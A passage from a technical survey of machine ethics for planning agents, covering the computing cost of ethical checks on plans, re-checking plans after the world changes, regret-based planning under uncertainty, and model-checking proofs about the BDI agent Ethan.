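An ethical check reaches the same verdict during planning as during deliberation if its inputs are the same, because the calculation is the same. Those inputs are a principle, a starting state, a sequence of actions and events, a model of their effects and, if the principle compares plans, a set of alternatives. The verdicts are guaranteed to match only if the sequence includes the steps that achieve every subgoal, the steps of the agent's other intentions and any exogenous events.

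Whether a plan is permissible can also depend on the alternatives, which are easy to overlook. Under the Asimovian principle, a plan is impermissible if another plan would have avoided the harm. Suppose the robot's plan ends with the bed blocking the doorway, and a blocked exit counts as a harm. A check limited to the plan library might allow this plan because every other plan in the library causes the same harm. A check by a planner that finds a free storeroom for the bed would forbid it, even though both checks apply the same principle to the same sequence of steps.

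The two checks can also agree while some steps are still open. If the plan is permissible however the agent achieves its subgoals and interleaves the steps, the agent can safely commit to it before making those choices. If the plan is impermissible in every case, the agent can reject it at once. When the verdict depends on a choice the agent has not yet made, a deliberation-time check has to look ahead, make its approval conditional on that choice, or test the remaining steps when the agent reaches them.

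## What each check costs in computing time

An agent may not have time to finish a moral check during either planning or deliberation, even when both checks would give the same answer. For example, an agent controlling an aircraft with failed brakes has seconds to choose a route. Checking a plan against some moral principles takes a single pass through it, while checking it against others can take far longer than making the plan did.

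### Three classes of problem

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets larger. It counts computational steps instead of seconds, so the result does not depend on the machine, and it usually considers the worst case. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar as an example. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good on its own requires judging each ingredient once. But some good ingredients taste bad together, so finding the best salad requires judging every combination, and each added ingredient doubles the number of combinations. Thirty ingredients have more than a billion combinations, and judging one per second would take 34 years.

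Three classes matter for judging plans:

- *Polynomial time.* The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Computer scientists call these problems tractable.
- *co-NP-complete.* A "no" always has short evidence that a program can check quickly, but a "yes" means that no such evidence exists. "Complete" marks the hardest problems of this kind. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.
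- *PSPACE-complete.* These are the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They are at least as hard as the co-NP-complete ones and probably harder. Finding a plan is one of them.

Lindner and colleagues worked out where their six principles belong when a program has to judge a finished plan:

| Principle | Class | What would show that a plan is impermissible |
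|---|---|---|
| Deontology | polynomial | a bad action in the plan |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | a set of actions the agent could have left out to avoid a harm |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | a set of harmful effects without which the plan misses a goal |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | the same, or a failure of one of four easier conditions |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | another plan that avoids a harm |
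| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | another plan that leads to a better state |

Under the do-no-harm principle, the evidence against a plan is short. It consists of one harmful fact and a list of actions to leave out, and a program can check it by rerunning the plan once. Under the last two principles, the evidence is a different plan, which may be very long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle has short rules, but moving 20 discs takes more than a million moves.

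Double effect also tests total utility, but only for the plan's final state. Utilitarianism takes a lot of computing time to check because it requires the plan to end in the best state the agent could reach.

A deontological check takes little computing time, partly because the modeller has already assigned each action a moral value and the program only looks it up. If the rule were "do not deceive anyone", somebody would first have to establish which actions deceive. Such results therefore depend on how a researcher formalises a principle. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, mention a 2005 analysis that found exponential time for both rule-based and consequentialist evaluation. They take the conflicting results as a sign that the subject is poorly understood. They also report that in the 2020 journal version of the work by Lindner and colleagues,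 a deontological test of goals takes linear time, as a test of actions does. A simple goal check therefore takes very little computing time.

### Why a utilitarian check is as hard as planning

Lindner and colleagues prove the utilitarian result by showing that a program able to judge plans by this principle could also tell whether any planning task has a solution. The factory task makes a convenient example. Its goal is a processed box on the deposit belt. The proof adds two facts, g₁ and g₂, both false at the start, and two actions:

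- a₁ is always possible and makes g₁ true.
- a₂ is possible only when the original goal holds, here when a processed box is on the deposit belt. It makes g₂ true.

Each new fact is worth 1 when true, and everything else is worth 0. The agent's new goal is only g₁, which the plan ⟨a₁⟩ achieves, ending in a state worth 1. Utilitarianism permits this plan only if the agent cannot reach a better state. The only better state is the one where both facts are true, which is worth 2, and to reach it the agent must first get a processed box onto the belt. The plan ⟨a₁⟩ is therefore impermissible exactly when the factory task has a solution. Here it does, and the agent can reach the better state with the sequence load, process, unload, a₂, a₁.

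The same construction works for any planning task, so the utilitarian check is at least as hard as planning. In terms of these classes, it is also no harder, because a program can do the check by searching for a plan that leads to a better state. The Asimovian result has a similar proof. If the modeller counts the missing delivery as a harm, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would deliver the box.

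This result matters less for a planner than for a BDI agent with a fixed plan library. The value of the best reachable state depends on the task, not on the plan under review, so a planner can search for that value once and compare every plan it finds with it. For the BDI agent, a full utilitarian check would mean solving the kind of problem that the library was meant to avoid. The agent could compare only the plans in its library, which is quick but can miss a better plan outside it.

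Ranking values instead of adding up utilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Grandi and colleagues prove that deciding whether some plan satisfies all of an agent's values is PSPACE-complete. Comparing two finished plans under their ranking is much easier, since the program only has to evaluate the formulas that express the values along two known sequences of states.

Planning only a few actions ahead also reduces computing time. Stenseke considers an agent that must find the best plan and can use each available action at most once. If the order of actions matters, four actions give 64 possible plans, and by the same formula ten actions give nearly ten million. If plans can have at most two actions, ten available actions give only 100 plans. But an agent that looks only two actions ahead will miss any harm that comes later.

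### The subsets of a 22-step plan

The do-no-harm test requires searching only through shortened versions of one plan, not all possible plans. The program either keeps or omits each action, so a plan with 22 actions has 2²², or 4,194,304, subsets, including the empty plan and the full plan.

Lindner and colleagues show that no method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. They turn 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether a row of switches can be set so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition gives three settings, such as "switch 1 is on, switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on", and holds if at least one of them is right. In the plan, the agent turns on all the switches, tests each condition, removes a harm if all the conditions hold, and then brings the harm back.

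The harm was avoidable only if the agent could have left out the last action and some of the switching so that every condition held. Whoever can judge the plan quickly can therefore solve the puzzle quickly. (In the printed proof, the action before the last sets the harmful fact to the value it already has, so nothing ever removes the harm. The argument works once that action removes it.)

### Sokoban with a cat and a train

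In his 2018 student project, Benninger measured how much computing time such tests take in practice. He used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares on a grid, and added two ways to do harm. A cat dies if the player steps or pushes a crate onto its square, and a train that passes at a fixed time crashes if a crate is on the track.

In the first of the four problems, the player has to push a crate onto the track to get past and can avoid a crash by pushing it one square further. The second adds a cat and an unavoidable crash. In the third, saving the cat requires a much longer plan. The fourth is the same as the third, except that an unavoidable crash happens at the first step.

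Benninger built his planner on Fast Downward, an existing planning program, and compared several ways of including morality in A\* search. Three versions calculated an exact moral cost for each partial plan by testing subsets of its actions. One tested every subset, another stopped at the first avoidable harm, and the third saved the states that earlier subsets had led to. An approximate version counted the harmful facts in the current state, whether or not the player had caused them. "Candidate checking" ignored morality until a plan reached the goal, then tested it. All the moral versions applied the exact test before accepting a plan.

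Each ran twice, once with an estimate of the distance to the goal and once without. The table gives both search times in seconds, as a range where they differ. The limit was one hour.

| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A\*, no moral test | 0.001–0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001–0.003 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Exact cost, every subset | 0.43–0.57 | 0.77–4.40 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
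| Exact cost, stopping at first harm | 0.009–0.015 | 0.68–3.52 | 0.25–0.32 | over 3,600 |
| Exact cost, saved states | 5.2–9.3 | 0.31–8.14 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Approximate cost | 0.008–0.011 | 0.037–0.039 | 0.17–0.21 | 744–775 |
| Candidate checking | 0.002–0.010 | 0.035–0.040 | 0.22–0.63 | 809–851 |

Avoiding harm also made the plans longer. They grew from 8 to 10 actions in the first problem, from 7 to 9 in the second, and from 5 to 22 in the third and fourth. The longer plans were much harder to test, because a five-step plan has only 32 subsets of actions, while a 22-step plan has about 4.2 million.

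In problem 4, candidate checking finished in under 15 minutes, while all three exact searches that applied moral guidance during planning ran out of time. Candidate checking considered 4,674 plans that reached the goal in one run and 5,619 in the other, but it could reject most of the bad ones almost at once because it tried the empty plan first. If the cat survives when the player does nothing, its death was avoidable and no further test is necessary. Only the last, permissible plan needed the full test.

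The exact guided searches also had to test partial plans. Many of these were permissible so far, and confirming that meant testing all their subsets. Benninger calculates that even a search that never took a wrong turn would test 8,388,606 subsets on the way to a 22-step plan. That is only about twice as many as for the finished plan alone, but real searches take many wrong turns and so test more.

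The estimate of the distance to the goal was less useful than usual because it ignored harm, so it kept directing the search towards the short cut over the cat. When the planner rejected one such plan, an almost identical plan, in which the player waits one step before killing the cat, still looked good.

### One unavoidable crash

Problems 3 and 4 have solutions of the same length, but the two methods that solved both took over a thousand times longer on problem 4, probably because its crash is unavoidable. The program can approve a plan at once if it ends without any harm. In problem 4 the final state always includes the crash, so the program had to verify that no subset of the 22 actions would have prevented it. This test probably took most of the time, since the approximate method needed more than 12 minutes even though it considered only one plan that reached the goal.

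The program tested roughly 5,500 subsets a second. At that speed, a 25-step plan would take about 100 minutes and a 30-step plan more than two days. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more steps in the same time.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every plan permissible under the Asimovian principle is also permissible under do-no-harm, so a planner might save more time by first checking whether any plan prevents the crash. In problem 4 no plan does, so this check would clear the crash for every candidate without testing any subsets. The check is harder in the worst case, but it should be easy here because the crash has already happened after one step. Benninger did not try this. He suggests merging shortened plans that lead to the same state, and forbidding even temporary avoidable harm so that the planner could abandon a harmful branch permanently. However,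 the second change would rule out useful plans that do brief harm, such as the boiler repair.

These four problems can't show which method is better in general, because they all come from one puzzle, two are nearly the same, and all the tests used one principle. Benninger expects guided search to do relatively better under principles where the empty plan doesn't allow an easy rejection.

The tests also used a simplified model that can give wrong verdicts. Fast Downward treats each move between two particular squares as a separate action. If the program leaves out the player's first step to the right, the second step starts from a square the player never reached, so the program skips it too. A person might expect the player to step right anyway and push a crate off the track. The program doesn't check this possibility, so it may approve a plan that caused an avoidable crash.

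Benninger wrote a more faithful model, but on one small example Fast Downward took 32.9 seconds to translate that model into the planner's own format, compared with 0.07 seconds for the simpler model. Translating the harder problems would have taken hours. A realistic planner might therefore take longer than these timings suggest.

There is also little to compare them with. Stenseke wrote in 2023 that machine ethics had no benchmarks for comparing ethical systems and that the computational complexity of ethics was largely unexplored. The newer system by Zhong and colleagues also uses Fast Downward, but because it works with action costs, its procedure doesn't require testing subsets. The tradeoff is that it doesn't consider whether a harm would have happened anyway.

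### The cost of labelling plans

Once plans have ethical labels, choosing among them takes almost no time. An agent that uses Ethan's ranking can keep the best plan so far and compare it with each new one. It would make two comparisons for the three routes in the brake-failure case, and 99 for a hundred routes. In each comparison, it only counts violations rank by rank.

But working out the labels takes computing time, and how much depends on what they record. If the model is deterministic, one simulation of a left turn shows whether the aircraft hits the runway lights. A label for harm used as a means takes far longer to work out, because the planner might have to check an exponential number of combinations for every route it proposes.

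Labelling risk can also take a lot of computing time. In Stenseke's example network of causes for a trolley accident, a public holiday affects how many operators are at work, rain and staffing affect their stress, and stress affects the chance of a runaway trolley. Calculating a probability in such a network, exactly or approximately, is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers a program can check quickly. The calculation is easy if each event depends only on the one before it, but simplifying the network this way may leave out a cause that matters.

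An agent that calls a planner in an emergency therefore saves no computing time by leaving the choice to deliberation. It may need more time, because it needs labels for every plan it compares, whereas a planner that judges plans as it finds them can stop at the first permissible one.

### Working out the labels in advance

With a fixed plan library, developers can label the plans before the agent runs. They can therefore run a 13-minute test on an office computer a month ahead, even though it would be too slow to use on a runway.

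Stenseke and Balkenius used a simple simulation to measure the benefit of storing ethical results. An agent repeatedly faced ten situations, each with several possible actions, and each action had a value between −40 and 40 that the agent did not know at first. One algorithm tried every action, then compared all the known values each time it had to choose. Another did the same but stored the best action for each situation as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best actions, but the one with rules used a twentieth of the computing steps. A third algorithm accepted the first action with a positive value, which was also fast but led to worse results.

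The saving depends on situations recurring exactly. The agent also learned the values by trying every action, which Stenseke and Balkenius recommend only where no action could be disastrous. Developers can instead label a plan library by simulation, but each label holds only for the starting conditions they simulated. If ten yes-or-no facts affect the outcome, each plan has 1,024 possible starting states. If the agent may also interleave two ten-step plans, it could carry out the steps in 184,756 different orders. Ethan limits these numbers by distinguishing only a few contexts.

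How much a moral check's computing time matters depends on what else the machine has to do. Stenseke and Balkenius note that in a self-driving car, the time needed for the ethical decision might be trivial compared with the work of training the system.

An agent with a deadline also needs a rule for what to do when time runs out before a check is finished. If a do-no-harm test has gone through half the subsets without finding an avoidable harm, the plan may still be impermissible. Treating it as forbidden could leave the agent with no plan in an emergency, but treating it as allowed means that the longest plans get the least thorough test. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers have to accept an answer that is good enough in the time available instead of the best one. The aircraft on the runway might simulate each route once and rank the routes by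 the resulting labels, with the subset tests reserved for plans that developers can examine before take-off.

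## What happens when the world changes after a plan is approved

An agent approves a plan as ethical based on what it believes at that moment. If the world then changes, the approval may no longer hold, even though the plan and the ethical principle are the same. For example, a delivery robot might approve a plan to cross a schoolyard at ten o'clock, when the children are in class, only for a fire drill to fill the yard with children at five to ten.

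The robot's planner might not react, because the gate is still open and the parcel will still arrive. Planners mainly monitor changes that would make a plan fail. Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*, describe a planner that records "protected links", which are facts that one action brings about and a later action needs. If a change breaks a link, the planner drops the plan and looks for another. The ethical approval also depends on the yard being empty, which the delivery itself does not require. Unless the designer makes the agent monitor that fact too, the robot may carry out a plan that its ethical check would now reject.

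### When to reconsider an intention

The robot could repeat the check after every step, but that may take too long if the principle is hard to compute. BDI researchers had already studied the same problem for intentions. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes a BDI cycle with an explicit test after each update of the agent's beliefs. If the test returns "true", the agent generates options, chooses its intentions, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer suits them. If it returns "false", the agent goes straight to the next action.

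A cautious agent reconsiders its plan at every opportunity, while a bold agent finishes its current plan first. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared the two in a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes before they disappear. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time thinking when they could have been moving. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had already disappeared.

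Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide, as it runs, whether to reconsider. It estimates how much better its next action would be after more deliberation and subtracts what it would lose by taking the time to deliberate. If the result is positive, it deliberates, and otherwise it acts. They report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies, though they assumed that it knew in advance how likely each kind of change was.

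These experiments measured how well agents achieve their goals, so a designer can't simply copy the best policy for an ethical check. Suppose there is a 2% chance that children are in the yard, and the designer counts driving among them as a loss of 100 and stopping to look as a loss of 1. Looking has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is greater than the loss from stopping. If the designer counts only deliveries, looking has no benefit and the robot never does it.

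### A planner with a legal and an ethical checker

Another approach is to check again whenever a relevant fact changes. Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, built an agent that does this for personal data. A company keeps data on seven servers, called nodes, some inside the European Union and some outside. The agent has to move a user's data to node 4, process it there to generate recommendations, and deliver the result to another node. It works as follows:

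1. The planner, an HTN planner that can revise its plans as it goes, finds the cheapest plan and sends it to a legal checker.
2. The legal checker tests each action against the EU's data protection rules. It accepts the plan only if every action is legal.
3. The planner submits the next cheapest plan, and so on, until it has enough legal plans or there are no more. In the experiments, the maximum was 16.
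4. An ethical checker compares the legal plans and picks the best.
5. The agent commits to that plan and carries it out one action at a time. If something changes, it can replan and go through the two checkers again.

The ethical checker uses six criteria in a strict order of importance: the technical safety of the nodes, the number of sensitive categories of data used, the bias of the processing, efficiency, regulatory protection, and the total amount of data. Designers can also give several criteria the same rank, and the checker then combines them with a voting method.

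The agent checks whether a plan is legal once the planner has finished it, and compares plans on ethical grounds when it chooses one. The legal checker can reject every plan, but the ethical checker always picks one of the plans it receives, without judging whether any of them is right or wrong.

### Two changes during a data transfer

In one scenario, the result has to travel from node 4 to node 5 through either node 3 or node 7. The ethical checker chooses a plan that uses node 7, because its safety level is high and node 3's is medium. Just after the processing, an outside incident reduces node 7's safety level to low. The route still works, and a planner that considered only cost would keep it, because node 3 is busy and a transfer to a busy node costs ten times as much. But the change triggers a new ethical check, and the agent switches to node 3 because safety ranks above efficiency.

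In another scenario, the result has to go to node 7, outside the EU. The agent plans to use five items of a user's data and has just loaded them at node 2, inside the EU. The user then withdraws permission for one item to leave the EU. The legal checker rejects the plan, and the agent replans with three items, one of which was in the original set.

The new set includes two sensitive categories, one more than the original set. The published tables list another option with four items, only one of them sensitive, and less biased processing than the original plan. If the route was the same, this option should have beaten both sets the agent chose under the six criteria. It may not have been among the 16 lowest-cost plans, or the researchers may have changed the data for this scenario, as they did with some parameters.

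The limit on candidates is a weakness in any case, because the planner selects them by cost alone and the ethical checker never receives a better plan that costs more. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using other selection criteria as well, or calling the checkers during planning to guide the search.

In both scenarios the change came early enough for a new check to help. If the user had withdrawn permission after the data reached node 7, a new check could have stopped further transfers but could not have undone the first one.

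### What repeated checking costs

Hayashi and colleagues compared three ways of connecting the planner to the checkers:

- In *default mode*, only the planner stores the changing facts, and the checkers query it whenever they need one. The agent replans and repeats both checks after every action and every change.
- In *subscription mode*, each checker declares which facts affect its norms and keeps its own copy of them. If an action succeeds without changing any of these facts, the agent skips the checks. If it observes an unexpected change, it replans and checks as in default mode.
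- In *all-subscription mode*, the checkers keep copies of all the changing facts, so nobody has to declare which ones matter. But almost every action changes some fact, so the agent repeats the checks nearly every time.

The table gives the computing time in seconds and the number of interactions between the planner and the checkers. It leaves out the times for all-subscription mode, which were close to those for default mode.

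| Change during execution | Time, default | Time, subscription | Interactions, default | Interactions, all-subscription | Interactions, subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.46 | 16,916 | 84 | 25 |
| A node fails | 2.38 | 1.32 | 46,038 | 121 | 35 |
| A node fails and recovers | 2.83 | 1.60 | 50,357 | 140 | 51 |
| A busy node and a quiet one swap | 2.31 | 1.15 | 24,617 | 104 | 35 |
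| A node becomes unsafe | 2.71 | 1.32 | 32,760 | 121 | 43 |
| A user withdraws one permission | 3.40 | 0.83 | 41,069 | 157 | 47 |
| A user withdraws two, one after the other | 86.02 | 49.70 | 92,655 | 337 | 73 |
| A user withdraws one, then a node becomes unsafe | 19.35 | 11.01 | 60,612 | 216 | 107 |

On average, subscription mode used 48% of the computing time and 0.13% of the interactions that default mode did. All the modules ran on one laptop, so the times include almost no communication delay. If the modules ran on separate servers and each interaction took a hundredth of a second, default mode's 92,655 interactions in the slowest scenario would add about 15 minutes, and subscription mode's 73 would add less than a second.

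These results support repeating checks selectively, at least for data transfers, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm. But 50 seconds would be far too long for an aircraft in an emergency, and the world may change again before the check finishes.

In subscription mode, the agent also continues without a new check if an action changes a relevant fact that no checker declared. In every mode, the agent can react only to changes it detects. Because the legal checker tests actions one by one, it could also approve two transfers that are harmless separately but together put enough data on one server to identify someone.

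### Checking at the last moment

A check at execution time uses the most recent information. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, sits between a military robot's control system and its weapons and intercepts any command that involves lethal force. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes how the governor turns information about the situation into logical statements and then tests them against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One prohibition covers targets close to a cultural landmark.

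The governor vetoes the command if it breaks a prohibition or if no obligation requires the use of force. The robot then resumes its mission, and the governor notifies the operator and the planning system, which can look for another plan. If the governor doesn't veto the command, it searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to hit the target with as little collateral damage as possible.

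The governor recomputes its evidence in each cycle, so a change since the mission began can alter its decision. But the decision can still be wrong if the evidence is wrong. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that the robot could tell legitimate targets from other people, and their test scenarios supplied this information in advance. The tests therefore show how the governor applies its rules to given facts, but not whether a robot could establish those facts in combat.

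Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, developed a "consequence engine" that simulates a robot's possible actions before it chooses one and predicts what would happen to the robot and to people nearby. Dennis and colleagues explain the idea with a person walking towards a hole. The engine scores each outcome separately for the robot and the person, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows all the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows only the actions with the least dangerous outcome for the person. The robot may then collide with the person (4) to prevent a fall (10).

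Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small robots, some of which stood in for people. With one "person" in danger, the robot prevented the fall every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on which "person" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls the robot "minimally ethical" but does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

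### What a late check misses

By the time a late check detects a danger, the agent's earlier actions may have ruled out the best response. Dennis and colleagues found an example when they rebuilt Winfield's experiment on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two "humans" start along one side. The robot can't tell that the humans are in danger until they have moved, so it begins by driving to the far corner, which is the closest it can safely get to its goal. In some runs, the hole then lies between the robot and one of the humans, so the robot can't drive straight to that human without falling in. A planner that took the humans' likely movements into account could have kept the robot within reach of both humans.

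Stopping a plan halfway can also do harm. Suppose the care-home robot has shut down the boiler to repair it, and an execution-time check then stops it from opening the casing because a resident has wandered into the room. If the resident stays there, the rooms remain cold, and the home scores lower than if the robot had never started. The check correctly protected the resident, but it only compared opening the casing with doing nothing at that moment, and did not account for how to get the heating back on.

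Arkin's governor replaces a forbidden attack with no attack, which works only if stopping is acceptable. That is a sensible default for weapons, but not for a robot lifting a patient out of bed. A consequence engine can do better if it simulates stopping as one of the options and looks far enough ahead to predict the harm. The planner can also require a safe way to stop after each step. For the boiler, the plan might put portable heaters in the bedrooms before the repair begins, so that the robot can stop at any point without leaving the residents cold.

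### A policy for every foreseen state

A defender of early checks can reply that the planner should approve a policy covering every state the agent may reach at each point in time, rather than a single sequence of actions. If something foreseen goes wrong, the policy already contains the response, and the planner took that response into account when it judged the policy.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses the example of Hal, who has diabetes and has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. In the simplest version, a new supply arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 probability that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Two moral theories apply: utilitarianism, which counts each death as −10, and an absolute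 rule against stealing.

The planner assesses each possible outcome of a policy in hindsight. Under a moral theory, the agent has reason to regret an outcome if another policy could have led to a better one and was also the better choice when the agent made its decision. Bad luck alone is therefore no reason for regret. For each theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that the agent would have reason to regret. The sum over all theories is the policy's "non-acceptability", and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

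Stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, and waiting for both hours has −8.4, because Hal dies with a probability of 0.84. A third policy, which the paper does not calculate, is to wait for one hour and steal if Hal is still alive. Its expected utility is −8. The same method gives these totals:

| Policy | Regret under utilitarianism | Regret under the ban on stealing | Non-acceptability |
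|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for both hours | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one hour, then steal | 0.76 | 0.4 | 1.16 |

Hal should therefore wait. (The printed formula counts every outcome that gives grounds for regret separately, which would raise the total for stealing at once. The paper's own figures of 0.84 and 1 count each theory once.)

The paper also tests a more detailed version, which runs for 200 minutes in steps of ten. Hal may be caught on the way, may search the house and go home again, and may leave money for Carla. A higher-ranked theory can now overrule the regrets of a lower one. The choice depends on the theories and their ranking:

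| Theories and ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's wellbeing and Carla's, ranked equally | steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's wellbeing ahead of Hal's | waits at home | 0 |
| Hal's wellbeing ahead of Carla's | steals | 0 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's wellbeing and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ahead of Carla's wellbeing | steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

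This version has 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner took 44 to 59 milliseconds to choose a policy. If Hal is caught on his way to Carla's house, the approval still holds, because the planner had already evaluated that possibility. This is a good reply to the objection that approval can become outdated, as long as the model includes every relevant change with the right probabilities.

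Those conditions are hard to meet outside a small example. The paper predicts that computing time and memory will grow exponentially, and it recommends the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. In the data network of Hayashi and colleagues, each of the seven nodes can be active or inactive, busy or not, and at one of three safety levels, and users can permit or forbid the export of each of 16 data items. That makes more than two trillion combinations, not counting where the data is. An agent that checks again after a change has to deal only with the combinations that occur.

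Wrong probabilities can also undermine the approval. If Hal's risk of dying were 0.2 an hour instead of 0.6, waiting would have an expected utility of −3.6, making it better than stealing even by utilitarian standards. But Hal would still go to Carla's house if he followed a policy that the planner had chosen on utilitarian grounds alone, using the higher figure.

An unforeseen state is worse, because the policy has no action for it. Suppose Carla comes home while Hal is searching, which the model does not include. If the program treats this as the closest state in its model, "Hal is searching the house", he will go on looking for insulin to steal when he could ask her for some. To avoid this, the agent has to recognise that its model no longer fits and return to deliberation. Ethan's rule of requesting new plans only after old ones fail would not be enough, because the search may be going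 as planned.

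## Which checks can be verified and explained

Before an aviation authority lets an unmanned aircraft share airspace with other aircraft, it needs evidence that the ethical check works, even in emergencies that never arose in test flights. Dennis and colleagues built Ethan on an existing BDI language partly because it would let them produce such evidence. They argue that authorities have to trust a human pilot's ethics, since nobody can predict how a person will behave. A BDI agent's rules are explicit, so engineers can read them and another program can analyse them.

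### Covering every choice

Model checking searches every possible run of a program to establish whether a stated property always holds, whereas testing tries only some of the possible inputs. Model checking a whole aircraft this way is impossible, because its speed, position and surroundings vary continuously. But a BDI agent selects plans according to its beliefs, and it either has a given belief or doesn't, so a model checker can often check every relevant combination of beliefs.

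Dennis illustrates this in her slides with a robot that has two rules: it stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The checker tests all four combinations of these beliefs and confirms that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The robot could still hit something if a sensor misses the obstacle or the brakes fail. Engineers have to test those parts by other means, but certification authorities already know how to assess them because vehicles with human drivers have similar parts.

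The checker for Ethan is called Agent Java PathFinder. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that it examines the same code the agent will run, and does so in advance, so it takes no time from the agent in operation. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) reports using it on a simulated car, partly to check that in an unavoidable crash the agent selects an obstacle with low potential damage over a worse one where it can.

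### The proofs about Ethan

In the paper that introduced Ethan, Dennis and colleagues applied the model checker only to the intruder case. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each manoeuvre could succeed or fail, and the checker explored every order in which the agent might try them. They verified four properties, all of the form

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

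Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes that its selected plan violates the concern φ, it must also believe that every plan it has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L. The four properties were:

| If the selected plan risks | then every untried plan must risk at least one of these |
|---|---|
| breaking the right-turn rule | breaking the right-turn rule, flying too low, hitting objects on the ground, hitting an aircraft |
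| flying too low | flying too low, hitting objects on the ground, hitting an aircraft |
| hitting objects on the ground | hitting objects on the ground, hitting an aircraft |
| hitting an aircraft | hitting an aircraft |

The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. That is quick, but the agent had only three emergency plans. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open how well the approach would scale.

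These four properties don't fully establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. After the failed left turn, the agent can return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft, or make an emergency landing, which risks the same violation and two others. The landing is worse under Ethan's plan order, but an agent that chose it would still satisfy all four properties because the only alternative also risks hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues write that adding more properties of the same kind can fully establish that the agent chooses the most ethical plan, but they print only these four.

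Dennis later described three ways of varying the aircraft example for the checker:

- The plans have no fixed content, and the checker tries every combination of concerns that they might violate.
- The plans and their consequences are fixed, and the checker varies which plans are available.
- The plans and their consequences are fixed, and the checker varies whether each plan succeeds.

Trying every combination of concerns gives the most general result, because it doesn't depend on what a planner proposed in one emergency. It also produces many more cases. With four concerns, each plan can have any of 16 sets of labels, so three plans can be labeled in 4,096 ways.

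The proofs also required changes to the agent. The checker could refer to the agent's beliefs but had no terms for ethical concepts. The researchers therefore made the agent record as beliefs which concerns had been violated and which plans had been used, and added rules for reasoning about them. They considered this undesirable because additions made only for verification can affect how the program runs.

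### What the proofs take for granted

Such proofs can show that the agent picks the least bad plan given its beliefs, the planner's labels and its ethical policy, but not that any of these is correct. A proof that the agent always follows its stored policy would succeed even if the planner had overlooked the staff member beside the runway, or if the agent used the reversed ranks from the program listing.

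A proof can include some of the outside world if the researchers model it. For the robot that keeps people from falling into a hole, Dennis reports that if the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes to be in danger, that person does not fall in. The researchers also used PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, to calculate the chance of a fall. This figure is more useful to an authority than a statement about beliefs, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions about how people and robots move.

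### Separating the evidence from the judgement

If a proof covers only the agent's reasoning, the designer can at least make clear where that reasoning begins. This is one purpose of the architecture with separate reasoners and an arbiter, which Dennis and Fisher proposed in 2018 in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. It works as follows:

1. The autonomous system sends its options to an ethical arbiter.
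2. Several "evidential reasoners" assess the options, each for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. They may use simulation or any other suitable method.
3. Each reasoner turns its findings into logical statements or equations.
4. The arbiter applies the ethical rules to these statements and returns its decision to the system.

The arbiter should be a declarative program, which expresses the logic of a decision instead of the order of the computer's steps. BDI agents, logic programs and constraint solvers are all declarative. Such programs are easier for people to read, and better verification tools exist for them.

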